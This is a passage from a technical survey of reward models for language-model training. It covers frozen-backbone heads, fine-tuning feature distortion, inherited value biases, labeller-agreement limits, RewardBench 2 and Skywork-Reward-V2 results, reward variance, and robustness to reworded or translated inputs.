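*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closer to testing general preferences. It describes a linear head trained on altered image captions, on top of frozen models that process both images and text. Across five backbones, the heads scored between 66% and 73% on Multimodal RewardBench. On the safety pairs, they scored 99.8% with a 2-billion-parameter backbone and 18.7% with an 8-billion-parameter one, which the paper attributes to response length. The head on the larger backbone picked the wrong response in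 about four of every five safety pairs, so a linear head can rely on the wrong feature, and a good average may hide this.

### How a random head can damage good features

The head usually starts with random weights, so the first updates to the backbone move the hidden vectors in a direction unrelated to quality. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains why this can hurt accuracy on unfamiliar inputs even when training appears to go well.

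For example, suppose an input has two parts, x₁ and x₂, and its correct score is x₁ + x₂. The backbone computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and the head multiplies it by v. Pretraining has already produced the ideal feature, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the model only has to learn v = 1. But x₂ is 0 in every training example.

If we train only the head, v moves to 1 and the score is right for every input. If we instead train both parts from a random start of v = 2, taking very small steps to reduce the squared error, the head weight v falls to 1.82 and the backbone weight b₁ falls to 0.55. Their product is 1, so the score is right for every training example. But x₂ was 0 in all of those examples, so b₂ received no gradient and is still 1. A new input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 therefore gets a score of 1.82 when it should get 1.

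Starting the head at zero doesn't solve this. v then ends at 0.79, b₁ rises to 1.27, and the new input gets 0.79. The backbone still changes for the kind of input used in training but not for the other kind, and no single head suits both.

Kumar and colleagues tested the prediction on ten image-recognition datasets. Compared with training only the head, training the whole network raised average accuracy on familiar images from 83% to 85% but lowered it on unfamiliar images from 66% to 59%. They then tried training the head first and the whole network second, which beat ordinary full fine-tuning by about one percentage point on familiar images and ten on unfamiliar ones. With the head already close to its final value, the rest of the network needed little correction, and its features moved 10 to 100 times less than in ordinary full fine-tuning.

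The damage from full fine-tuning depended on good pretrained features and a large shift between training and test images. With weaker features or a smaller shift, full fine-tuning could beat the frozen backbone even on the unfamiliar set. Yang and colleagues took their result with 8,000 pairs as confirmation that the same damage occurs in reward models. But the frozen model's lead was on a very small test set and disappeared on MT-Bench, and the model it was compared with used LoRA rather than full fine-tuning. Feature distortion is a plausible problem for reward models, but this result is weak evidence for it.

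### Keeping the language head as a regulariser

Yang and colleagues' own remedy was to keep the original language head next to the reward head and train both on the same hidden vectors. The total loss is:

L = (1 − α) · L_reward + α · L_text, with L_text = −log σ(β log π(y₊ | x))

L_reward is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and π(y₊ | x) is the probability that the language head gives to the preferred response. The second term penalises the backbone if this probability falls. The group set α to 0.01 and β to 0.1, so the reward loss still dominated. They call the result a generalizable reward model, or GRM. It did better than plain LoRA at every data size, with the same Gemma 2B starting model and test sets.

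| Test set | GRM, 8,000 pairs | GRM, 40,000 pairs | GRM, 400,000 pairs | Gain over plain LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback (familiar) | 69.0 | 71.5 | 73.2 | 1.1 to 2.9 points |
| HHH-Alignment | 71.9 | 78.7 | 79.8 | 6.4 to 8.4 points |
| MT-Bench | 69.8 | 73.0 | 73.4 | 2.1 to 3.9 points |

With a linear reward head on Mistral 7B, the regulariser raised the average RewardBench score from 68.2 to 78.3 with 40,000 training pairs, but only from 76.3 to 79.5 with 400,000. More data could therefore provide much of the same benefit. The regulariser still helped with full fine-tuning on a large dataset, where an 8-billion-parameter GRM scored 87.0, compared with 84.7 for an existing reward model with the same starting model and data.

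The regulariser also made the reward model harder to exploit, at least when other models, rather than people, judged the responses. The group used another reward model as the gold standard, trained proxies on 20,000 pairs that it had labelled, and used each proxy to pick the best of up to 405 responses. With Mistral-based proxies, the gold reward rose by about 1.5 with the GRM and about 0.5 with the plain reward model. In a separate test on 100 prompts after PPO training, GPT-4o preferred the policy trained with the Mistral-based GRM 73% of the time and the other policy 21%.

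The reason the method works is less clear. If it helped only by preserving what the backbone learned in pretraining, ordinary pretraining text should work as well as the preferred responses. The two worked equally well with 400,000 pairs. With 40,000, pretraining text raised HHH-Alignment accuracy from 70.3% to only 74.5%, while the preferred responses raised it to 78.7%. The two were level on MT-Bench. Some of the gain may come from extra training on good responses, but this is uncertain because HHH-Alignment is small.

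The group released several GRMs. Many later papers studied them, including some on what else a reward model keeps from pretraining.

### Values inherited from the starting model

Christian and colleagues compared ten leading open reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. They used 54 prompts, variations on questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half of the prompts asked about the best thing and half about the worst.

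The researchers used reward models to score single words as complete answers to prompts. The words came from the Big Two dictionary, which psychologists compiled to measure two broad kinds of value in language. *Agency* covers individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", and *communion* covers relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". The researchers ranked 263 of these words by score for each prompt and reward model.

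When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just a tendency to score certain words highly. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

These differences are relative, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their highest-scoring tokens. In a search of the whole shared vocabulary, the top ten tokens for a Llama-based model included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, compared with five and zero for a Gemma-based model.

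A second dictionary, of moral language, gave less consistent results. For positive questions, Llama-based models favoured words about authority and fairness, while Gemma-based models favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. For negative questions, only the difference in care clearly reversed.

The same agency and communion pattern appeared in the language models themselves, before anyone had turned them into reward models. The group found it in the word probabilities of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, both in the instruction-tuned versions and in the ones that had only been pretrained. They also compared larger models, using this score for each word:

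s = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

Here p is the probability a Gemma model gives the word, and q is the probability a Llama model gives it. Up to a scaling factor and a constant, log q − log p is the implicit reward that would turn the Gemma model into the Llama model. The weight ½(p + q) keeps words that are unlikely under both models from dominating. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of the two families, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

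The ten released reward models differed in family, size and training data, so Christian and colleagues also trained the matching Llama and Gemma pair described in the previous section and tracked their word rankings during training. Training on the 77,000 Skywork preference pairs changed both models' rankings but did not make them the same. The gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 updates, and then stayed roughly constant until training ended at 9,600 updates.

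The group also trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second collection. The gap between the Llama and Gemma models shrank as the number of pairs grew, but it took about 100,000 pairs or more to remove most of it. The choice of collection made little difference.

That figure isn't a general threshold. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 3B preferred communion even more strongly than the Gemma one. Its gap from the others didn't narrow during training on the Skywork pairs and remained after 106,000 pairs from the other collection. The GRMs that Yang and colleagues had trained on Gemma and Llama also differed strikingly, even after more than 630,000 pairs. Their regulariser is a likely cause, because it preserves the backbone's ability to generate text, but nobody trained matching models without it on the same data.

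The comparison also can't detect a bias that the Llama and Gemma families share, because their reward models could agree perfectly and both be wrong. The controlled runs all used LoRA, so they don't show whether full fine-tuning would have removed more of the difference.

Almost all of these tests scored single words. Preference data consist mostly of much longer responses, so training may have little effect on how the model scores one-word answers, leaving the backbone's original leanings unusually visible there. An earlier study by members of the same group found similar patterns in high-scoring responses of two and nine tokens, which are still short. Christian and colleagues also didn't train policies on their reward models. It is still unknown how much a reward model's preference for "freedom" over "love" affects a chatbot's answer to a real question.

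### Transfer and unwanted biases

The GRM results suggest a trade-off. Staying close to the pretrained model improved accuracy on unfamiliar pairs, but it may also have preserved a difference in values that ordinary training would have reduced. Nobody has measured both effects in one controlled experiment, so we don't know how much of that difference a developer must accept to get the gain in accuracy.

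Malik and colleagues advise building the reward model and the policy from the same model family. This raises a similar problem, because the two models may share biases from pretraining, in which case the reward model won't correct those biases in the policy.

Not every bias comes from the backbone, though. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave reward models questions they could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. Two of Skywork's second-generation 8-billion-parameter reward models, trained with the same pipeline, preferred the wrong suggestion 24% of the time when built on Qwen and 31% when built on Llama. A Llama-based reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, trained with a different pipeline, did so 58% of the time. Preference training seems to have mattered more here than the starting model, although three models are too few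 to be sure.

Developers can sometimes remove a bias without retraining the backbone at all. Fein and colleagues took the average hidden vector of responses with some feature, such as verbosity, and subtracted the average for responses without it. This gives a direction p, scaled to length one. They then removed that direction from each hidden vector before the head scored it. For a linear head, this is the same as editing the head:

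w · (h − (p·h)p) = (w − (w·p)p) · h

The left side changes the hidden vector, while the right side changes only the head weights w. So a head on a frozen backbone doesn't have to use all the information in the hidden vector. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits only the head weights of five released reward models, including two GRMs.

The method worked for features that lie roughly along one direction. In a test that picked the best of 64 responses, removing the length direction cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.10 to 0.04 across five reward models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Similar edits reduced the penalty for expressing uncertainty and, in most of the models, the preference for answers in certain positions.

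The bias toward agreeing with the user was harder to remove. Edits that made the reward models less likely to accept wrong suggestions also made them less likely to accept correct ones, or did other damage. When a bias shares a direction with something useful, a linear edit can't separate the two, so developers have to change the backbone or find better preference data.

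## How well does a fine-tuned reward model predict preferences?

On new pairs from the same source as its training data, a fine-tuned reward model typically agrees with the label about 65% to 80% of the time, where guessing gets 50%. Part of the remaining error comes from the labels themselves, because people who compare the same two responses often disagree. Some benchmarks avoid this disagreement by using pairs in which one response is plainly right, and the best reward models score well on them. But using a reward model with a higher benchmark score to select responses or train a policy doesn't always produce better responses.

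### Why disagreement between labellers limits accuracy

Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose choices they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the reward model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as a second labeller would have. Agreement was lower at Anthropic, where researchers agreed with crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, as Bai, Jones and colleagues reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

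An agreement rate doesn't directly give the highest accuracy a reward model can reach, but it does set a range. For each pair, let q be the share of labellers who would pick the more popular response. A perfect reward model always picks that response, so it matches a randomly chosen labeller with probability q. Two labellers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Averaged over all pairs:

highest possible accuracy = E[q] and agreement = E[q² + (1 − q)²]

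Stiennon and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. If labellers picked the more popular option with the same probability on every pair, that probability would be about 0.83, and a perfect reward model would predict 83% of their choices. If instead they were unanimous on 44% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would still agree 72% of the time, but a perfect reward model would predict only 72% of their choices. Real data probably lie between these extremes, so accuracy in the seventies may be close to the limit.

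Better labels raise the limit. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority choice of three labellers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for models that read both text and images, reports that clearer instructions also helped, raising how often all three annotators agreed on correctness from 61% to 75%. Discarding doubtful training labels is less useful, since Stiennon and colleagues found that the reward model learned less from low-confidence comparisons than from confident ones but still did better with them than without them.

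Some disagreement reflects real differences in taste. For *Beyond the Binary* (2024), three annotators estimated how a wider group would divide over 150 pairs. The reward model's predictions matched these estimates much less closely on subjective questions, where several answers were acceptable. A reward model can also agree closely with its labellers and still miss what matters. Ziegler and colleagues warned in 2019 that testing a model with the same labellers who trained it shows only that it has learned their judgments, including their quirks.

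In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a prompt and choose between the responses of two anonymous models. The best conventional reward model they tested, with 70 billion parameters, matched the vote 66.6% of the time. GPT-4o, prompted to act as a judge, reached 67.7%. By July 2025, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the company Skywork had reached 77.3%, and an experimental version 79.8%. Each pair of responses has only one vote, so the data can't show how close these scores are to the highest score a model could achieve.

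### How RewardBench 2 works

The first widely used benchmark for reward models, *RewardBench* (2024), tested them on pairs covering chat, reasoning and safety. Its labels seem sound, even on items that models often get wrong. Ahrabian and colleagues had three doctoral students relabel 50 items that their ten best models most often got wrong, and the students' majority label matched the benchmark's on 98% of them.

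By 2025 the best models scored about 95% on RewardBench, which left little room to tell them apart. Some training data also overlapped with the benchmark. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), Skywork removed 4,957 pairs from its first preference dataset because they matched RewardBench prompts.

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be harder and less exposed to such overlap. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from chatbot users. Twenty language models wrote most of the responses. In five of the six domains, the reward model scores one good response and three bad ones, and gets credit only if the good one comes first, so guessing gets 25%. This is stricter than comparing pairs, because a reward model that beats each bad response 90% of the time would beat all three only 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent.

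The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Part of the score depends on ranking every correct answer above every incorrect one. The rest depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a reward model scores the correct colours between 1 and 3 and the best wrong answer at 0.5. The ranking is right, but the gap of 0.5 is smaller than the spread of 2. In training, this reward model would push the policy toward the highest-scoring colour more strongly than away from wrong answers.

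The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. The table shows how the researchers identified good responses, along with the scores of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model and of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was used as a judge.

| Domain | Prompts | How good responses were identified | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree | 84.6 | 75.5 |
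| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked the constraint | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority answer, then a manual check | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | Rubrics and a manual check | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 495 | Bad responses answered an altered prompt | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | Manual check | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

Even the best reward model fails on a third of precise instructions, such as "answer without the letter u". Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead in mathematics is unsurprising, since a model that writes out its reasoning can work through the problem before judging. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so the comparison doesn't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would judge.

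The score of 84.1 dates from July 2025. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) still lists it as the highest among the scalar reward models in its comparison, ahead of 78.2 for a model built on Qwen3 8B and 76.5 for one with 70 billion parameters. The experimental Skywork version scored 86.5. More elaborate systems have since done better than the standard version. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (May 2026) describes a language-model judge that combines a rubric for each prompt with an overall score and programmatic checks. This judge beat the Skywork model on RewardBench 2.

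### Better data and larger models

The Skywork model uses an ordinary scalar head and the plain Bradley–Terry loss, so its lead comes largely from its data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (*Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025) started with 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million.

The team first ran eight rounds of labelling with human annotators, who could search the web, run code and consult language models but had to make the final decision themselves. In each round, the team trained a reward model and tested it on the human labels. They then searched the unchecked data for pairs similar to those it had ranked wrongly or with little confidence, retrieving up to eight for each pair it got wrong and at most one for a pair it got right with a confidence of 0.9. Language models labelled the retrieved pairs, guided by similar examples that people had already labelled.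 This produced about a million pairs.

The remaining millions of pairs went through automatic filters. One filter accepted an existing label if the best reward model so far agreed with it, and otherwise used language models to decide. The other required agreement from a second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, and from either the language models or the first reward model.

Without this filtering, more data hardly helped. In an early version of the experiment, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs failed to beat the reward model that the team had started with. By contrast, about 290,000 filtered pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to overtake the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters, on the average of six benchmarks. (At the other extreme, Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better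 than chance.)

The human work mattered most. In tests of a single round, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be noise, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. The way people labelled also made a difference:

| Labelling method | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Starting reward model | 71.0 |
| People saw only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
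| People also saw notes on the task and guidelines for judging it | 72.1 |
| People also used search, code execution and other tools | 74.2 |

Each method used a different set of pairs, which alone could account for differences of up to 0.6 points. The first gain is within that margin, but the gain from tools is well outside it.

Liu and colleagues trained seven reward models of different sizes on the same 26 million pairs. The table compares them with two older models on RewardBench 2, the Chatbot Arena votes, and pairs with one correct and one wrong response, as determined by a program or answer key.

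| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Human votes | Correct vs wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8 | 62.2 | 62.5 |
| Older INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | 76.5 | 64.2 | 64.4 |
| V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 61.3 | 65.3 | 68.3 |
| V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 68.3 | 67.6 | 70.5 |
| V2, Qwen3 4B | 75.5 | 69.5 | 74.7 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 78.2 | 70.6 | 75.1 |
| V2, Llama 3.2 1B | 64.3 | 66.6 | 67.4 |
| V2, Llama 3.2 3B | 74.7 | 69.1 | 72.1 |
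| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 77.3 | 83.4 |

The older Skywork model and the last one in the table share a backbone, so the new data and training settings account for the 15-point gain on human votes. Even the 0.6-billion-parameter model predicted the votes slightly better than the older 70-billion-parameter one. But it scored 15 points lower on RewardBench 2, largely because it got only 34.0 on Ties, compared with the larger model's 86.2. Good data can therefore make up for small size on some tests but not others.

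Scaling the Qwen models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters added 17 points on RewardBench 2 but only 5 on human votes. The Llama models jumped 8 points on the votes between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on the same pairs and showed no such jump, so neither size nor data alone explains the Llama jump.

### Does higher accuracy lead to better responses?

A reward model's RewardBench 2 score usually predicts how well it performs in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each prompt in seven standard tests, with all responses written by one 8-billion-parameter model. The reward models' average results across the tests had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. The benchmark's Factuality domain was the best predictor, while Focus and Ties were weaker.

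Benchmark scores were much less closely linked to policy quality in reinforcement learning. In the PPO experiment, some of the more accurate reward models produced worse policies because they came from outside the policy's model family. The bad reward models, including some trained on deliberately reversed labels, did score low on the benchmark. But reward models that came from the policy's own family and were trained on similar prompts produced policies of similar quality, even though their scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5.

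Frick and colleagues tested the link with human judges. They used nine leading reward models to rank 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they paired the top response in each ranking with a randomly chosen lower one and trained a copy of Llama on these pairs. They used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which adjusts a policy to favour the preferred responses without reinforcement learning. Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes comparing the nine resulting policies and three unmodified Llama models.

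The original model's Arena score was 1178. The best of the nine policies reached 1216, which means users would prefer it to the original about 55% of the time. Four reward models, including the largest, with 340 billion parameters, produced policies that scored slightly lower than the original, though within the margin of error. A 7-billion-parameter reward model produced a policy that scored 1204, higher than the 1173 from a 20-billion-parameter reward model in the same series.

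Accuracy on human votes predicted these results better than any other measure the group tried, with a correlation of 0.77. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results, but all nine models were near the top of RewardBench, and small differences in score among them meant little. This doesn't contradict the findings of Malik and colleagues, who compared reward models ranging from very bad to very good.

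The sample was also small. With only nine models, a correlation of 0.77 could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95 by the usual approximation, and the group picked it from many candidate measures. The design also favoured accuracy as a predictor, because the test votes, the final judgments and most of the training prompts came from Chatbot Arena. The reward models ranked only responses from the original policy. They were not tested on a policy that had changed in response to their scores, which is when their errors matter most.

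Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's results in its weaker categories, such as mathematics or hard prompts, predicted the outcome better than its average did. They suggest that a policy can exploit any weak area during training.

### Why the spread of scores matters

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showed mathematically that this can make an accurate reward model less useful than an inaccurate one. Their key quantity is *reward variance*, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to one policy's responses to the same prompt:

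Var[r(x, y)] = E[(r(x, y) − r̄(x))²], with y drawn from π(· | x)

Here r̄(x) is the average score of the policy's responses to prompt x. If the policy's likely responses all get nearly the same score, the variance is close to zero and the scores give the training algorithm almost no basis for favoring one response over another.

Suppose a policy writes responses A, B and C equally often, and their true qualities are 1, 0.9 and 0. One reward model scores them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, which is perfectly accurate. It uses the rest of its range to separate all three from gibberish, which the policy never writes. A second reward model scores them 0.8, 1 and 0, so it wrongly ranks B above A. In a simple policy with one adjustable parameter per response, true quality rises at an initial rate of:

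Σᵢ πᵢ² (rᵢ − r̄)(gᵢ − ḡ)

where πᵢ is the probability of response i, rᵢ its score and gᵢ its true quality, and r̄ and ḡ are the averages. This comes to 0.0011 for the accurate reward model and 0.062 for the inaccurate one, so the policy at first improves 56 times as fast with the reward model that makes a mistake. The mistake costs little because A and B are almost equally good. Later in training it would matter more, since the second reward model would steer the policy toward B.

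Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten. This result covers ordinary language models, but the proof that an accurate reward model can be worse for training applies only to simple policies like the one above, with exact gradients. In some of the group's experiments, which used models of up to 8 billion parameters, a policy trained on a high-variance proxy did better than one trained directly on the gold reward.

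Multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold, so the group normalised the scores before comparing reward models. The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may separate one policy's responses clearly and give another's nearly equal scores, so no single reward model is best for every policy. This may partly explain why Malik and colleagues found such different results across model families, though they did not test it.

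### A test on image captions

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* also warns that a reward model's accuracy may not match its results in best-of-n, search or reinforcement learning. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* gave a clear example in October 2026, using the kind of linear head on a frozen backbone described earlier. Training needed no human preference labels because each real image caption was paired with an altered copy, which might, for example, change a red fence to a blue one.

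With a 32-billion-parameter backbone, the head scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, while GPT-4o scored 65.8%. Reading the vectors from a layer below the top of the network added 5.8 points in a test with a smaller backbone.

But benchmark scores hid differences between heads. The researchers trained two heads on separate parts of the same data. The heads scored about the same on the benchmark categories the researchers relied on (59.7% and 60.3%), but differed more at spotting descriptions of things not in the image (72.0% and 78.4%).

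Higher accuracy did not ensure better selection either. On those same benchmark categories, a head on an 8-billion-parameter backbone scored 65.8% and one on a 2-billion-parameter backbone scored 60.2%. But when they picked from 16 answers that an 8-billion-parameter model had written to hard questions about images, the head on the smaller backbone was right 77.6% of the time and the head on the larger one 74.0%. Taking the most common answer gave 66.8%. An untrained method, which picked the answer to which a language model assigned the highest probability, got 76.0%, so the trained heads had no clear advantage over it.

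The researchers then retrained the smaller head on 3,462 pairs of the policies' own outputs, using automatic checks to label one response in each pair correct and the other wrong. When this head was used to select from 16 captions, the share of captions mentioning an absent object was 5.1 percentage points lower than with the policy's default captions. The heads trained on altered captions had not reduced this share. However, the retrained head's accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%, because the benchmark compares responses from other models and the head had learned to recognise the mistakes of the policies it was scoring.

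The loss of benchmark accuracy may be avoidable. With a 4-billion-parameter backbone, a head trained first on altered captions and then on the policy's outputs scored 69.0%, compared with 68.0% for the original head. The study covers only one round of retraining, and its main gain is in image captions rather than text conversations. The same automatic check supplied the caption labels and measured the improvement. By that check, the captions mentioned fewer absent objects, but nobody tested whether people preferred them. The researchers advise anyone choosing a reward model to test how well it picks the best of their own policy's responses.

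## How much accuracy is lost on unfamiliar prompts and responses?

Rewording or translating the responses typically lowers a fine-tuned reward model's accuracy by 5 to 12 percentage points. Switching to preference pairs from another source lowers it by about 5 points on average. Changing only the prompts seems to have a smaller effect. A change of subject can have a much larger one, and a reward model trained on general chat may do no better on mathematics than guessing.

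In the experiments behind these figures, researchers created the shift by editing or translating the test pairs or by switching to another dataset, not by optimising a policy.

### Translated and scrambled summaries

LeVine and colleagues made an early measurement in 2023, using a single reward model from the OpenAssistant project built on DeBERTa, an older language model that reads text in both directions. The test pairs were English summaries with human preference labels, similar to the reward model's training data. They machine-translated the prompts (the texts to be summarised), the summaries, or both into French, Spanish and German, then averaged the results over the three languages.

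| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, more than three times as much as translating the prompts did. The translator may have caused some of that loss by garbling good summaries, which would make the original labels wrong.

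Calibration also got worse when the summaries changed. The gap between average confidence and accuracy can't be larger than the ECE, and the two are equal if the reward model is overconfident in every bin. Assuming it was, average confidence was about 87% on the English pairs and 86% on the pairs with translated summaries, so confidence fell by only one point while accuracy fell by almost seven. With translated prompts, the same calculation gives an average confidence of about 81%, so confidence fell more than accuracy and calibration improved.

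To vary the size of the shift, the group also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. When they changed only some of the words in the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, which left the reward model overconfident. When they changed most of the words, confidence fell too, and calibration was better than on the unchanged English text.

A reward model can be well calibrated on random words and still be useless for ranking them. If it gives two strings of random words nearly equal scores, its confidence is close to 50% and it ranks about half the pairs correctly. It is also unclear whether the original labels mean anything for such text. Mild shifts are more dangerous because the text still looks normal enough for the model to score it with high confidence.

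Translation was a mild shift by this standard, with results close to those from changing about 15% of the words. LeVine and colleagues suggest that the backbone already represented a French sentence much like its English equivalent because it was pretrained on many languages. They also proposed flagging unfamiliar pairs with an "energy score" computed from the two rewards.

### When the score barely depends on the prompt

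Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than LeVine and colleagues expected. One benign reason is that anything a strange prompt adds equally to both responses' scores cancels out of the Bradley–Terry comparison.

The other likely explanation is that the reward model relies on how well a summary is written. A reader can often tell which of two summaries is better written without seeing the original text, so a model that relies on writing quality will keep much of its accuracy when the prompt is nonsense. This is a real weakness, because the model will also give a high score to a polished summary of the wrong text.

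Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DARM*, trace this problem to the training data. In some preference pairs, the better response would be better after almost any prompt. These pairs can teach the reward model to ignore the prompt, which the group calls context neglect. Their remedy adds a term to the training objective that increases the *conditional mutual information* between the prompt and the score:

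I(prompt; score | response)

This measures how much the prompt reduces our uncertainty about the score once we know the response. Suppose the response is "Paris", and the prompt is equally likely to ask for the capital of France or of Italy. If the reward model gives a score of 2 after the first question and −1 after the second, the prompt determines which of two equally likely scores the response gets, so the mutual information is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the score is 1 after both questions, the mutual information is zero.

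Swapping the two scores, so that "Paris" gets 2 as the capital of Italy, would also give 0.69. The extra term therefore only makes the score depend on the prompt, and the reward model still has to learn the right dependence from the preference labels. Liu and colleagues report that their method improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data and led to better policies after reinforcement learning.

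This weakness varies among reward models. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model from 2025 almost always detected the mismatched responses in RewardBench 2's Focus domain, so its scores must depend on the prompt to some extent.

### Rewording without changing the meaning

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests smaller changes than translation. It alters the pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change the correct ranking. Some edits use fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text or adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate ordinary noise with typing errors, paraphrases by a language model, or translation into Spanish and back. A third group targets particular subjects. For code, one edit adds the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the faulty one.

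The tests covered seven reward models with scalar outputs, from 3 billion to about 30 billion parameters, and three generative ones of up to 70 billion. All ranked near the top of RewardBench. Accuracy fell substantially across models and edits, sometimes to below 50%, and neither larger models nor generative ones clearly held up better. The scalar model that was most accurate on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 edits.

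RewardBench's mathematics pairs are flawed because the correct solution always puts its final answer in a typeset box and the wrong solution always puts it under an "Answer" heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to 73% in one case, so the reward model's high score had apparently depended partly on format.

The group then trained their own reward models from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model, using human ratings of single responses. They had a language model paraphrase each response y as ỹ, and they penalised any difference between the scores of the two versions:

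L = (r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

Here s is the human rating, and α, set to 10, controls the strength of the penalty. The table compares this model with one trained without the second term.

| RewardBench category | Plain, original pairs | Plain, altered pairs | With penalty, original pairs | With penalty, altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
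| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The plain model lost 9 to 21 points of accuracy across all the edits, and 5 to 12 points from paraphrasing alone. The paraphrasing figure is probably a better guide to everyday use, since few people make edits like surrounding their text with twenty quotation marks.

The penalty raised accuracy on altered pairs in three of the four categories, even though the model had trained only on paraphrases and most of the edits were of other kinds. It also lowered accuracy on the original pairs in all four, by 2 to 6 points. On safety, the loss was large enough that the plain model was still more accurate on the altered pairs. Using the paraphrases as extra training examples without the penalty also reduced the drop in accuracy caused by the edits, but by less.

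The researchers also used both reward models to select responses, which they either showed directly or used to fine-tune a policy. A language-model judge preferred the results from the reward model with the penalty in up to 59% of comparisons. No human judges checked these preferences.

### Three ways to get a score from a language model

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to get a score, one of which is a reward head.

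An *explicit reward model* is the design described so far, with the score r(x, y) = w·h(x, y).

An *implicit reward model* has no reward head. Its score depends on how much training has changed the probability of the response:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here π is the language model being trained, π₀ is the same model before training, and β is a fixed scaling factor. Direct preference optimisation trains a policy by fitting this score to preference pairs, so every policy trained this way is also an implicit reward model.

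The *generative reward model* in this comparison receives the prompt and response followed by a question, such as whether the answer is correct. Its score is the probability it assigns to "Yes" as the next word.

Earlier studies found implicit models less accurate than explicit models on new responses, even though both can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss. To explain this, Razin and colleagues calculated how one training update changes the score of a response that isn't in the training data. They assumed the backbone stays fixed and only the output layer changes.

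For an explicit model, an update on a preference pair moves w in the direction of h₊ − h₋. A new response with the vector h therefore changes its score by:

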